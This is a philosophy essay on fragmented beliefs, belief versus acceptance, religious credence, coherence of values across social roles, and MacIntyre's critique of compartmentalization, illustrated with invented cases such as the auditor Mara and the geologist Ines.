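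Elga and Rayo therefore represent a person's beliefs with an access table. Each row lists a situation in which the person has to choose or answer, and the information available to her there. The first witness's table has "thin, bearded" in the row for line-ups and "fat, beardless" in the row for sketches, and the second witness's table has them the other way round. Given what she wants, the table predicts what she will do in each situation.

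Rows such as "at work" and "with family" might be too broad for Mara's table. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which Ron plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. His moves and his advice draw on different beliefs at the same time, in the same room and with the same people. If Mara's brother calls her at the office, her tone on the phone might reflect what she believes as a sister, while the notes she types during the call reflect what she believes as an auditor.

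A full account would also cover which evidence affects which fragment. Egan points out that if every new fact entered all the fragments, they would grow more alike and the fragmentation would gradually disappear. For example, when Mara's brother joked at the christening about his customers paying in cash, she may have remembered it only as a joke of his and not as a fact about a taxpayer.

### Norby's objection

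Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments only describes such cases and doesn't explain them. To begin with, he doubts that fragments correspond to anything in psychology. What a person remembers depends heavily on cues. A picture of an octopus may remind her of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders, even though both memories belong to the same memory system. If her beliefs about the two animals conflict, the fragmentationist has to divide that single system into separate fragments.

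Fragmentationists could reply that fragments are a useful way to model people, regardless of how the brain stores beliefs. Norby objects that the model's prediction is circular. The model seems to predict that a person will act as if p is true when the fragment containing p is active. But he thinks that a fragment's being active can only mean that its beliefs are guiding her, so the prediction is just that she is disposed to act as if p is true when she is disposed to act as if p is true. If psychologists discovered what triggers each belief, their findings would explain her behavior and we could drop the fragments.

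Elga and Rayo accept that an access table could become a mere list of what someone does in each situation. To avoid this, they choose situations narrow enough to capture most of her behaviour but broad enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. The mismatch with psychology doesn't trouble them, because decision theory also assigns people degrees of belief without describing the machinery that produces them. The philosophers Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum, by contrast, tie fragments to how the mind stores information. Egan calls the threat of triviality an open and urgent problem, which seems right.

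Fragmentationists may be able to answer this objection in the case of roles. If Mara has a fragment for work, many of her beliefs should change together when she arrives there, including ones we haven't asked about. Suppose we learn from three questions that she is more suspicious of cash businesses at the office than at home. We could then predict how she would answer a fourth and a fifth question at the office, which we couldn't do from a list of her past answers alone. If her answers changed one by one, with no pattern, we would have no reason to say she has a fragment for work.

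Norby's last argument is harder to answer. Fragmentationists can at least claim that someone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances, but so will someone who doesn't believe p. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may go along with your description to keep the conversation moving, even though I know the tooth isn't gold. If belief requires only acting on p in some settings, we can't distinguish believing p from playing along.

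### Accepting without believing

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it in a context in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992). In one of his examples, a person planning a building project has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To be safe, she accepts the top of each range for planning purposes, without believing that the total will be that high. If she were betting on the actual total, she would name a lower figure.

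Bratman distinguishes belief from acceptance, which is taking something for granted when deciding what to do. On his view, a reasonable person doesn't believe something in one context and not in another at the same time. Her beliefs respond to evidence rather than convenience, aren't normally under her direct control, and should fit together into one view of the world. What she accepts can vary with context and can rest on practical reasons, including loyalty. Someone whose close friend is accused of a crime may take the friend's innocence for granted when deciding whether to invite him to dinner, even if the evidence against him is strong.

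On this view, Mara could believe everywhere that her brother probably doesn't pay his taxes, yet take it for granted at his table that he does, because a sister should. Taking it for granted would be a policy rather than a second belief, so it wouldn't contradict the first. We could test this by looking at what she does when only the truth matters. If her brother asked her to invest in his firm and she quietly allowed for a large unpaid tax bill, her trust at the table was acceptance rather than belief.

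Van Leeuwen (2014) makes a related proposal in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*. In his account, factual belief operates in every practical setting, governs other attitudes such as imagination, and is vulnerable to evidence. A WGBH (2014) article about his theory illustrates the first two properties. Children pretending a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie still know not to bite it, and people who imagine keeping a cat on Pluto assume it will need food.

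According to Van Leeuwen, religious credence typically lacks these marks. Instead, people experience it as guidance on how they should behave, elaborate on it freely, and defer to special authorities on it, such as a priest or a holy book. This makes it closer to imagination than to factual belief, though people may take it very seriously. Levy (2017) notes that Van Leeuwen extends the idea to ideological beliefs, so it could apply to what someone affirms at a party conference as well as at church.

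In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy denies that sensitivity to context has much to do with religious content. He argues that beliefs about ordinary facts also vary with context, and that theological and supernatural beliefs often guide what people do well outside religious settings. Good evidence supports the first claim. In 2013, Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked professional physical scientists to judge statements such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of these false explanations under time pressure than when they could take their time. The second claim also seems right for many believers. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in hospital even when they know they may die.

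In *Two paradigms for religious representation*, Van Leeuwen (2017) replies that Levy misrepresents his notion of factual belief and is out of step with much of the cognitive science of religion. His subtitle mentions a physicist and a playground, which suggests where they disagree. A physicist may fall back on everyday intuitions about motion when she is tired, but she will correct herself if given a minute. A child on the playground who says that the climbing frame is a ship isn't making a mistake, and more time wouldn't change what he says. Time to think could therefore help distinguish the two cases, so Levy's evidence about hurried answers supports his view less than it first appears to.

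The transfusions are harder for Van Leeuwen to explain, and he can reply only that these people are not typical. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that he offers no systematic evidence on how many religious people are make-believers and how many are true believers. True believers have a single map of the world that includes God's creation, and they reject whatever conflicts with it. Without such evidence, we have reason to think that religious credence exists, but not that it is the usual attitude of religious people.

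### The geologist

Consider Ines, an invented geologist. On weekdays she teaches that the local granite is 300 million years old. On Sundays she affirms with her congregation that God made the earth less than 10,000 years ago. She could be a case of at least three different things:

- She has two fragments, and sincerely believes in an old earth at work and a young earth at worship.
- She believes in a young earth everywhere, and accepts the old dates for the purposes of her job.
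- She believes in an old earth everywhere, and holds the young earth as a religious credence.

Some real people are like the second Ines. In 2007, the *New York Times* reported on Marcus Ross, whose doctoral dissertation described marine reptiles that vanished about 65 million years ago, although he believed that the earth was at most 10,000 years old. Ross said that palaeontology and scripture were different paradigms and that he was keeping them separate. His dissertation contradicted his faith about the age of the earth, but he didn't believe both.

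To tell which of the three descriptions fits Ines, we need a decision that depends on the age of rocks, because all three predict that she will say the same things in the lecture hall and the church. Suppose the church treasurer asks her after the service whether the congregation should invest its savings in an oil well. The site is promising only if its rocks have had millions of years to form oil. If she believes in a young earth in every setting, she should advise against it. If her young-earth view is a credence, she should recommend the site, even though she is still in the church.

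If Ines's beliefs are fragmented, it is much less clear what she would do. She is at church, which should activate her belief in a young earth, but the treasurer has asked a question about geology, which should activate her belief in an old one. To avoid the triviality that Norby warned about, we would have to decide beforehand whether the place or the question determines which belief is active, and then test that on several other questions.

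Fragmentation also fits best when a person hasn't noticed the inconsistency. Lewis revised his beliefs as soon as he considered them together. Ines must have noticed hers, since a student will have asked about it by now. If she carefully considers the conflict and still affirms both dates, each in its own setting, it becomes more likely that one of her attitudes isn't an ordinary belief, though this isn't conclusive. Egan mentions people who become convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything, then go and play billiards. They know about the conflict, but they can't play without relying on causes. But Ines could get through a service without believing in a young earth, as many churchgoing geologists do.

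### Two stories about a dead man

Experiments on beliefs about death come closer to ordinary religious life. The anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris worked in a rural community in Madagascar where people honour their ancestors and expect them to intervene in the lives of their descendants. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (2008), they told each participant one of two short stories about a man who had died. In one, he fell ill and died in hospital, and the story dwelt on his corpse. In the other, his descendants dreamed of him and had done the work on his tomb that custom requires. Astuti and Harris then asked whether various parts of his body and mind still worked, for example whether his heart beat and whether he remembered where his house was.

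After both stories, participants aged eight and over mostly said that death had ended the man's bodily and mental processes. But when they had heard about the tomb, they were more likely to say that some mental processes continued. Adults said this more often than children did, especially about knowing and remembering. So people learned the biology of death first and only later came to believe that ancestors live on.

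The results show that a reminder of ancestral practice can change what people say about the dead. They don't show that anyone held contradictory beliefs, because different people heard the two stories. The stories may also have changed how people understood the questions. Someone who has heard about a corpse may take "does he remember his house?" to be about the body in the hospital, while someone who has heard about the tomb may take it to be about the ancestor. "The corpse remembers nothing" and "the ancestor remembers his house" can both be true. A clearer test would be to ask the same people about the same man after each story, and then ask them to explain any changes in their answers.

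In *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (2012), Cristine Legare and colleagues reviewed studies of how people explain illness, death and the origin of species. They found that people often combine natural and supernatural explanations without contradicting themselves. Sometimes people apply the two kinds of explanation to different things, saying, for example, that animals evolved but God created humans. Sometimes they mention both without working out how they fit together. Sometimes they use a natural cause to explain how something happened and a supernatural one to explain why it happened to a particular person. In South Africa, for example, some people who knew that a virus causes AIDS said that a witch had led the victim to an infected partner.

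Legare and colleagues also report that supernatural explanations often become more common with age, which agrees with the results from Madagascar. Education doesn't seem to eliminate them. But supernatural and natural explanations coexist so easily because most of them answer different questions. Ines could combine the two if she believed that God made the earth slowly, through the processes she teaches. She can't combine them while affirming that the earth is less than 10,000 years old, because that date and the one she teaches answer the same question.

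### When inconsistent beliefs are reasonable

Egan argues that it can be more rational to be fragmented than unified. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, it helps to confine them to a few situations so that they don't spoil the rest. If the evidence strongly supports p, someone who believes p in some settings and suspends judgment in others is better off than someone who consistently believes not-p. By the same reasoning, it is better for Ines to believe in an old earth only at work than not at all. But nearly all her evidence favours an old earth, so believing in it everywhere would be better still, if she could manage it. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo likewise conclude that rationality doesn't require ordinary people to see everything that follows from their beliefs, but does require them to often think in ways that make their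 minds more unified.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, suggests that even a careful person with no need to keep some beliefs separate from others should have some inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a historian believes every claim in her long book. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. All these beliefs seem reasonable, but they can't all be true. If the book makes 300 claims, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She should therefore be confident of each claim and also that at least one is false.

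Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies that the historian's beliefs can be both rational and inconsistent. If her mind is fragmented, he argues, the requirement of consistency doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a unified system of beliefs. If her mind is unified, she has all her claims and their justifications in view at once, so she has no good reason to expect an error. Neither argument is convincing. Even if the requirement doesn't apply to a fragmented mind, its beliefs can still conflict, and Lewis called his own beliefs inconsistent. Even a historian with a perfect memory could have relied on an archive that misdated a letter. Lai worries that taking such possibilities seriously would lead to scepticism about nearly everything, but the historian can allow for a 1 per cent chance of error in each claim and still believe it.

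Even if the paradox shows that some inconsistent beliefs are reasonable, it doesn't excuse Ines. The historian's evidence supports each of her beliefs, including the one in the preface. Ines's evidence can't support both of her dates, because the more likely it is that the earth is hundreds of millions of years old, the less likely it is that it is under 10,000 years old, and they can't both be more likely than not. The historian's inconsistency comes from adding up hundreds of small risks of error, whereas Ines's comes from only two beliefs. Lai remarks that the same preface would be absurd in a book with only two claims, if the author clearly remembered both and the reasons for them.

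The historian's beliefs also stay the same whoever asks. She tells her publisher, her students and her family that each claim is probably right and that the book probably contains an error, and she can print both statements in the same book. If she told her colleagues that a treaty was signed in 1648 and her congregation that it never was, her admission in the preface that the book probably contains an error would not explain the difference.

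## Whether rationality requires coherence across roles

Ines's two dates for the earth can't both be right, wherever she is when she gives them. No comparable fact settles how much loyalty should matter to Mara, so anyone who calls her values irrational needs a different kind of argument. One such argument has three premises:

1. Mara is one agent.
2. Rationality requires one agent's attitudes to fit together.
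3. Values that differ between roles do not fit together.

It follows that Mara is irrational. "Attitudes" here include beliefs, intentions, preferences and values.

The argument concerns structural rationality, which depends on how a person's attitudes combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts it with substantive rationality, which depends on responding to reasons. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse is substantively irrational because the reasons against it are so strong. Ravi, one of the entry's examples, believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that his beliefs clash. If Mara's values clash in the same way, her supervisor and her brother could agree that she is irrational without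 agreeing on whether impartiality or loyalty deserves more weight.

### One human being, one agent

According to the philosopher Carol Rovane, Mara could be more than one agent even though she is one human being. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argues that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. This unity takes effort, and people can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several. One human being could therefore be several persons, and a group of human beings could be one person.

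Auditors who agree on a policy for missing receipts and apply it to every firm are reasoning from a shared point of view. When Mara audits the baker, her conclusions need to fit with those of her fellow auditor Jonas more than with what she thinks as a sister. Rovane holds that people who achieve unity as a group tend to become less unified individually, because some of their thoughts and actions now belong to the group's point of view. If Mara the auditor and Mara the sister are two agents, a difference between their values is no more irrational than a difference between Mara's values and her brother's.

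Christian List and Philip Pettit, who think that groups can be agents, found it "little short of comic" to suppose that each human being contains several identities with voices of their own. A better reason to doubt this is that Mara's roles share so much. She remembers at home what she did at work, and she pays for both lives from one bank account. When her brother's file arrives, she has to decide whether to hand it over, and she can't decide well if she ignores either the office or her family.

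Rovane's account also shows that the word "agent" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means a human being, Mara is obviously one agent, but we still need to know why all of a human being's attitudes should fit together. If it means whoever is committed to rational unity, the demand for unity is part of the definition, but we need to know how far Mara's commitment extends. She probably wants a single policy on how to spend her money, but she may not want one on when to ask people for receipts.

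### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

Suppose Mara believes she ought to hand over her brother's file but doesn't intend to. Broome thinks rationality requires her to avoid this combination, and that she can do so either by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. Philosophers call such a requirement wide-scope. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she could comply only by forming the intention, since she believes she ought to hand over the file.

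The difference matters most when the belief is terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If the requirement is narrow-scope, and everyone has a reason to be rational, then Ava has a reason to intend to kill everyone merely because she believes she ought to. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it unacceptable. On the wide-scope view, Ava can satisfy the requirement by dropping the belief instead.

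However, a wide-scope requirement of coherence across roles would do little to help Mara's critics, because she could satisfy it either by asking her brother for receipts or by letting the baker off. Her colleague, who goes easy on firms that send him wine, could satisfy it by going easy on every firm.

In *Why be rational?*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2005) doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. He argues that not all requirements of rationality are wide-scope, so the problem of bootstrapping returns. Dropping the belief that one ought to do something merely because one doesn't intend to do it does seem a poor way to reason. He also finds it unclear what a reason to be coherent would be, and points out that people don't usually treat coherence as a reason. When Mara decides whether the baker has hidden income, she looks at his till rolls, since a conclusion isn't true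 just because it matches her other opinions.

On Kolodny's account, the pressure to be rational comes from a person's beliefs about her reasons. If Mara thinks she has decisive reason to hand over the file, she will feel that she must, and a separate requirement of coherence adds nothing. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, he calls the idea of such requirements the "Myth of Formal Coherence". Broome, one of his opponents, is convinced that we ought to satisfy requirements of coherence but, according to Daoust (2020), has not found a satisfactory argument for this.

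Kolodny still has to explain why incoherent attitudes look irrational. There is a good explanation for beliefs. The evidence never sufficiently supports both a statement and its negation, so anyone who believes both holds at least one belief that the evidence doesn't sufficiently support. The explanation works less well when a person's reasons leave her a choice. Suppose she has good enough reason to go to the supermarket and good enough reason to stay at home, and can get to the supermarket only by bike. She may reasonably intend to go, and she may reasonably not intend to get on her bike, but something is wrong if she does both. Since neither attitude is at fault by itself, the fault seems to lie in the combination.

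Values often leave a choice of this kind. There is probably no exact weight that Mara has to give to loyalty, so she could be near one end of the reasonable range at work and near the other at home. A defender of coherence might say that this is where we need a requirement on combinations, but it is hard to see what is wrong with Mara's different weights unless they defeat some purpose of hers. She can ask the baker for receipts, lend her brother money, and succeed at both, whereas the woman without her bike will fail to reach the supermarket.

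A defender of coherence requirements could also agree that Mara is rational. The philosopher Alex Worsnip thinks structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and neither reduces to the other. He proposes that attitudes are incoherent when a person can't comfortably keep them all once she is fully aware of having them. If someone knows she must get on her bike now to go shopping, knows she doesn't intend to get on it, and feels no pull to change anything, then she doesn't really intend to go shopping.

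By this test, Mara's remarks that loyalty always comes first and that impartiality always comes first are incoherent, because she would want to qualify one as soon as she heard them together. The values she holds "as an auditor" and "as a sister" pass, because she can state both in one sentence and feel no need to revise either. Worsnip's test has trouble with some other cases, such as people who seem to see clearly that they ought to stop smoking and still light a cigarette. It isn't obvious how that can be both possible and incoherent on his view.

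Other philosophers have tried to derive a reason for coherence from something else people need. Bratman's proposal, self-governance, is the most promising for Mara's case. If her values changed with whatever group she was with, we might doubt that she was running her own life. But she knows how her standards differ and can explain why, so her self-governance seems to depend more on understanding the differences than on removing them.

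### Coherence in law and in a life

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was wary of coherence on more general grounds. In *The Relevance of Coherence* (1992), he described it as fashionable and suspected that its popularity in moral and legal philosophy owed much to John Rawls. Raz's arguments about courts are useful here because branches of law, like roles, can have different principles.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning*, Raz thought coherence in court decisions was sometimes desirable but that other considerations could outweigh it. A judge may have to choose between the morally best decision and one that fits better with existing law. Raz asked why she should ever give up the better decision for coherence, whereas many legal theorists would ask what could justify her in departing from existing law.

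Raz argued that courts can reform the law only one case at a time. A legislature can replace a whole area of law at once, but a judge who improves one rule may leave it in conflict with the rules around it. This gives her a reason to keep her decision in line with neighbouring rules, though not with the whole legal system. Raz therefore favoured local over global coherence. Barbara Levenbook defended a similar view, arguing that a decision can fit the principles of its own branch of law very well while making the system as a whole less uniform.

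People also tend to change piecemeal. If Mara began asking her brother for receipts while the rest of the family went on lending freely, she would cause a quarrel without making anyone more impartial. She has reason to keep her conduct reasonably coherent within the family and within her work, but this argument doesn't give her a reason to make the two alike.

Ronald Dworkin wanted more coherence than Raz did. He thought judges should interpret the law as a single coherent set of principles, because only a community governed by common principles can justify forcing people to obey. That is a good reason for Mara to treat the baker and the garage alike, since she uses the state's power over both, but it doesn't apply when she lends money to her brother, because she has no such power over him. Dworkin also accepted that law has separate branches, and he let judges give priority to the principles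 of the branch they were working in. But he gave this priority less force where the boundaries between branches didn't match distinctions that the people subject to the law thought important. Mara's boundary between audits and family dinners would probably pass this test, while her colleague's boundary between firms that send wine and firms that don't would not.

### What it takes for values to fit

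If values "fit together" when they don't contradict each other, the premise that values differing by role don't fit together is false of Mara, because putting the role into each value removes the contradiction. Legal theorists generally mean more than consistency by "coherence". Neil MacCormick, for instance, holds that legal norms are coherent when they serve some common value or principle. Mara's values may lack that kind of unity, but it is much less plausible that rationality requires such unity than that it requires consistency. She could also achieve it easily. The principle "Treat people as your relationship with them entitles them to be treated" covers both the baker and her brother, but it is so general that it would unify almost anyone's values.

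Philosophers disagree about whether coherence requirements apply only to attitudes that a person has at the same moment or also to attitudes at different times. Suppose Mara's ranking of values changes on the train home, so that she never has both rankings at once. She would then violate no requirement that applies only to attitudes held at the same moment. The critic could reply that Mara is still a loyal sister while she is at her desk, just as she still believes that Paris is in France while she is asleep. That seems right, but at her desk she values loyalty in family matters, which is compatible with impartiality in audits.

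Requirements that apply across time are harder to state, because they must let people change their minds and take some time to adjust to new circumstances. The most widely accepted ones forbid dropping beliefs or intentions arbitrarily. Dropping them because of a change of role is not obviously arbitrary, but it can be when the person is still deciding about the same thing.

### Paying twice for the same Saturday

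Economists and philosophers often argue that incoherence is costly because it can be exploited. In the usual version, called a money pump, a trader finds someone with circular preferences, such as Herb's among shares in car makers, and charges him a small fee for each swap until he is back to the share he started with. Someone whose preference between two options reverses with her role can be exploited in a similar way.

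Suppose Mara has next Saturday free. At work she would rather spend it on her backlog, and she would pay 5 euros to swap it for a working Saturday. At home she would rather spend it with her family, and would pay 5 euros to swap back. Petra, who arranges the office rota and happens to live next door, offers her the first swap every morning and the second every evening:

| Time | Mara's Saturday | Total paid, in euros |
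|---|---|---|
| Monday, before work | Free | 0 |
| Monday, at work | Working | 5 |
| Monday, at home | Free | 10 |
| Tuesday, at home | Free | 20 |
| Friday, at home | Free | 50 |

Each day costs her 5 + 5 = 10 euros, so after five days she has paid 50 euros and has the same free Saturday she had on Monday morning. She could have kept it without paying, which she would prefer in either role.

The example depends on Mara treating each preference as unqualified. At work she must think a working Saturday is better than a free one, and pay for it, without considering what else she could use the day for. If her preference is only that "as an auditor" she would like to clear her backlog, it doesn't follow that she should buy the shift. Giving up the Saturday and the money affects the rest of her life too, so she still has to decide how much the backlog matters compared with her family.

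She must also fail to look ahead. If she knows on Monday morning that she will swap back that evening, she is choosing between a free Saturday for 10 euros and a free Saturday for nothing. She will keep her money, even though she would still rather work. But even with foresight, she may spend money to control her later choice. If the rota closes at noon on Friday, she makes the last swap at work, so on Thursday evening she might buy non-refundable train tickets to stop herself from giving up her free Saturday the next morning.

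Finally, the example needs a trader like Petra, who meets Mara in both roles and knows how her preferences change, and few people have such a neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers, including David Lewis, think that vulnerability to such a trader reveals irrationality but doesn't explain it, since a loss that will almost certainly never happen doesn't seem like the kind of thing that could make someone irrational. This is a fair objection to the usual money pump, but people can also lose money by reversing themselves without meeting a trader. Mara could volunteer for shifts in the morning and cancel them at night, paying a babysitter's cancellation fee each time.

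Mara could stop the loss by deciding on Sunday evening how she will spend the following Saturday and refusing to reconsider unless something important changes. She would then pay Petra 5 euros once if she decides to work, and nothing if she decides to keep the day free. She can follow this rule even if she still wants to work on her backlog every morning, so she doesn't need to rank work and family the same way in both roles.

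The rule would make sense even if Rovane were right and Mara were two agents. Each agent would have paid 25 euros to undo what the other had done, like flatmates who keep changing the thermostat. Flatmates can prefer different temperatures, but they would be wise to agree on a setting. The loss therefore gives Mara a strong reason to plan how she uses what her roles share, but no reason to make her strictness with the baker consistent with her trust in her brother.

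### Reasoning as a community's norm

The argument from exploitation depends on the assumption that Mara should judge her choices by their consequences. Leibo and colleagues, who model people as asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, treat judging by consequences as one community's norm among others. In their 2026 paper, they apply this view to expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 30 per cent chance of 100 euros has an expected value of 30 euros, so someone who chooses by expected value would take it over a certain 25 euros.

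According to Leibo and colleagues, people learn this procedure in communities that enforce it, such as economics and engineering. A journal will reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't defend a decision with a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Other communities reason well in other ways. The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows, yet a 2021 study found that expert Hadza bow makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in their designs. Most participants justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught it.

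Even logical reasoning varies with the setting, since people who fail to apply a rule of inference in an abstract puzzle often use the same rule easily in an argument. Leibo and colleagues conclude that being rational means thinking and acting by the standards of reasoning that prevail in one's community and context. On this view, a demand for coherence across roles would itself be a norm, and philosophers and economists may care about it more than auditors or congregations do.

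This may explain why some people are embarrassed to find that they have paid twice for the same Saturday, but Mara is still 50 euros poorer, whether or not the people around her approve of totalling the payments. The example involves no probabilities, so it doesn't rely on expected value. It requires only that she prefers more money to less and compares what she had at the start with what she had at the end. If her congregation taught her to regard the payments as gifts to a neighbour, she might not have lost anything she cared about. But then she would have different preferences, which an economist could describe just as easily.

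It is harder to say whether the theory leaves room to criticise a community's standards. In an office where everyone else judged each swap on its own and teased anyone who kept a running total, an employee who kept one would be the only person who could see where the money was going. But by Leibo and colleagues' definition, she would be irrational there because she departed from the prevailing standard.

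Leibo and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that predicting successfully and achieving goals can reinforce a standard of reasoning, especially in communities that rely on feedback from the physical world, as scientists do. A critic could therefore show the employees their bank statements and point out that their way of judging swaps defeats their aim of keeping their money. This kind of criticism works whenever a community can see that it is failing to reach its goal. It doesn't help when the goal itself is the problem, as in a blood feud, or when the community's standards also determine what counts as success.

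The theory explains how standards change better than it explains whether they improve. Leibo and colleagues follow the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in describing a scientific revolution as a change in norms. Reformers bring it about by founding journals and gathering their own reviewers, and a worse standard could presumably win in the same way. The authors call their view of rationality descriptive, so someone could accept it and add a separate account of which standards are good. But if their view is only descriptive, it can't show that the demand for coherence is mistaken. Children learn to multiply from teachers who mark wrong answers, but seven times eight would still be 56 if the teachers stopped, so explaining how people learn a standard doesn't settle whether it is correct.

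Their own case for the theory supports the same point. They recommend it for its simplicity, and presumably think simplicity is a good reason to accept a theory, not just one that their colleagues reward them for giving.

### Everywhere, or only where roles meet

If rationality required coherence across all roles, Mara would have to give impartiality and loyalty the same weight in each of them. She would have to become stricter with her brother, easier on the baker, or a little of both. She would then know in advance which value should take priority when her roles conflicted. But such conflicts are rare, and every day her audits would be worse or her family more suspicious.

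The narrower demand is that Mara should reach one answer when a single decision falls under more than one role. Her brother's file is the obvious case. The Saturday is a less obvious one because she never thinks about it in both roles at once, but it counts because her choices at work and at home are about the same day. So the demand applies wherever roles draw on the same time, money or promises, even if the person deals with them in different places. This makes it fairly broad, but Mara can still ask the baker for receipts without asking her brother for them.

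The narrower demand is more reasonable because Mara gets something she wants by meeting it. But people can avoid it by failing to notice that a situation involves more than one of their roles. When her brother joked at the christening about customers who pay in cash, Mara had no decision to make and could change the subject. Someone trying to make her values coherent across all her roles would have had to think about the joke that evening.

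The demand for coherence should therefore cover situations where a person can foresee her roles meeting, and so should the indices on her values. Mara took a job auditing firms in the city where her brother runs one, and she could have told her supervisor about his firm in her first week.

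## Integrity and compartmentalization

If Mara had told her supervisor about her brother's firm in her first week, nobody could accuse her of failing to plan. Some people would still say that she lacks integrity, because she demands paperwork all day and asks her brother no questions in the evening. Integrity means standing by one's commitments as one person. According to an old and demanding view, this requires a person to show the same character in everything she does. *Integrity and Fragmentation* connects this view with Aristotle, who thought that nobody could keep the virtues in separate compartments, and with a psalm that asks God for "an undivided heart".

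Compartmentalization means keeping the standards of one role out of another, neither applying them there nor using them to examine what one does. Mara does this to some extent every day, but critics of compartmentalization usually have much worse cases in mind.

### The railway official

Alasdair MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a railway official called J. J grew up in a society with sharply defined roles, where he learned that a good person performs the duties of his own roles and keeps out of other people's. He was a father and the treasurer of his sports club. At work he scheduled trains, monitored their drivers and dealt with breakdowns. Early in his career he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly to attend only to his job, and he got used to not knowing. Later the freight was munitions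 and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, J said that he hadn't known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty. MacIntyre assumes he was sincere.

J's defence isn't absurd, because some roles do require people to ignore what they know. MacIntyre gives the example of an examiner who should award a prize to the competitor with the highest marks, even though that competitor is also the most arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office can't use his job as an excuse for returning a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid. MacIntyre offers no rule for telling such cases apart, but he thinks a moral agent must be able to do it in practice and give reasons. A plausible reason here is that a prize for marks would be unfair if the examiner also judged personality,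 while nothing a lost property office does is important enough to justify risking somebody's life.

We can set out MacIntyre's argument in six steps:

1. Moral agents answer for what they do intentionally, for what they should have noticed about it, and for at least some effects they could have predicted. They also answer for the standards they reason by.
2. To answer for those standards, a person must be able to judge her roles from a standpoint outside them.
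3. She can develop that standpoint only in settings where people question established standards together.
4. A compartmentalized society lacks such settings.
5. People who live in one therefore become largely unable to question their roles.
6. They help to bring this about, so they share responsibility for it.

The first step already conflicts with J's defence. J thought his only duties were those that came with his roles, and MacIntyre replies that J was responsible for accepting this without asking why. J could protest that everyone he knew accepted it too, so MacIntyre has to explain how anyone comes to question what a whole society takes for granted.

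In MacIntyre's explanation, a person must first think of herself as someone who brings her own character to each role, and as answerable to others for more than how well she performs it. She also needs enough confidence to conclude that she should refuse to do something that nearly everyone thinks a person in her role should do. MacIntyre thinks this takes two virtues, integrity and constancy. People with integrity refuse to be one kind of person in one setting and quite another elsewhere, so they limit how far they will adapt to any role. People with constancy keep pursuing the same goods over long periods, even when their surroundings change.

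Someone who has only confidence in her own judgment could become a crank. She may be generalising from too little evidence or favouring a person she likes, so she needs co-workers, relatives or friends who will question her reasoning at length. MacIntyre wants them to question actual decisions as well as theories. He expects to find such people in certain kinds of household, workplace, school and church.

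### How people stop asking

In the 1970s MacIntyre took a minor part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry. Executives gave somewhat different answers to substantially the same question depending on whether they were speaking as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could seriously consider reducing total power consumption when they spoke as consumers and citizens, but not when they spoke as executives.

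Every society has different norms for different roles. MacIntyre calls a society compartmentalized when people in each sphere of life also disregard considerations from other spheres and have no setting in which they can judge the spheres from outside. For example, a power company executive who proposed at a policy meeting that customers should use less electricity might get a laugh or no answer. If he persisted, his colleagues would stop treating him as a participant.

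MacIntyre also describes corporate scientists who follow different rules about deception in three settings. Their chief executive may exaggerate the progress of their research to support the share price, and they have no right to speak out. If they falsified the same data in a journal, other scientists would expose and expel them. At a party, they may lie to impress a stranger or escape a bore. They often switch between these sets of rules without noticing. MacIntyre advises asking of one's own society "what it needs you and others not to know".

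Steps 5 and 6 are hard to combine, because it seems harsh to blame people for not questioning their roles if their society has left them unable to do so. MacIntyre admits that their situation looks like grounds for a plea of gravely diminished responsibility, but he rejects the plea because he thinks that not questioning a role takes effort. Even a ticket seller has to choose whether to work cheerfully or sullenly, carefully or carelessly. Anyone who thinks about how best to do a job will sometimes find reasons to go beyond its requirements or against them. People have to train themselves to stop thinking at that point every time, even if others encourage them to.

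J looks worse than the executives, who didn't notice that they were switching standards. He could declare with pride that his way of life was the best one, so he had judged his life as a whole to at least that extent, and he had chosen not to look beyond his roles. MacIntyre concludes that J was guilty even though he didn't know what his trains carried, and that a whole social order shared his guilt.

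### How hard it is to step back

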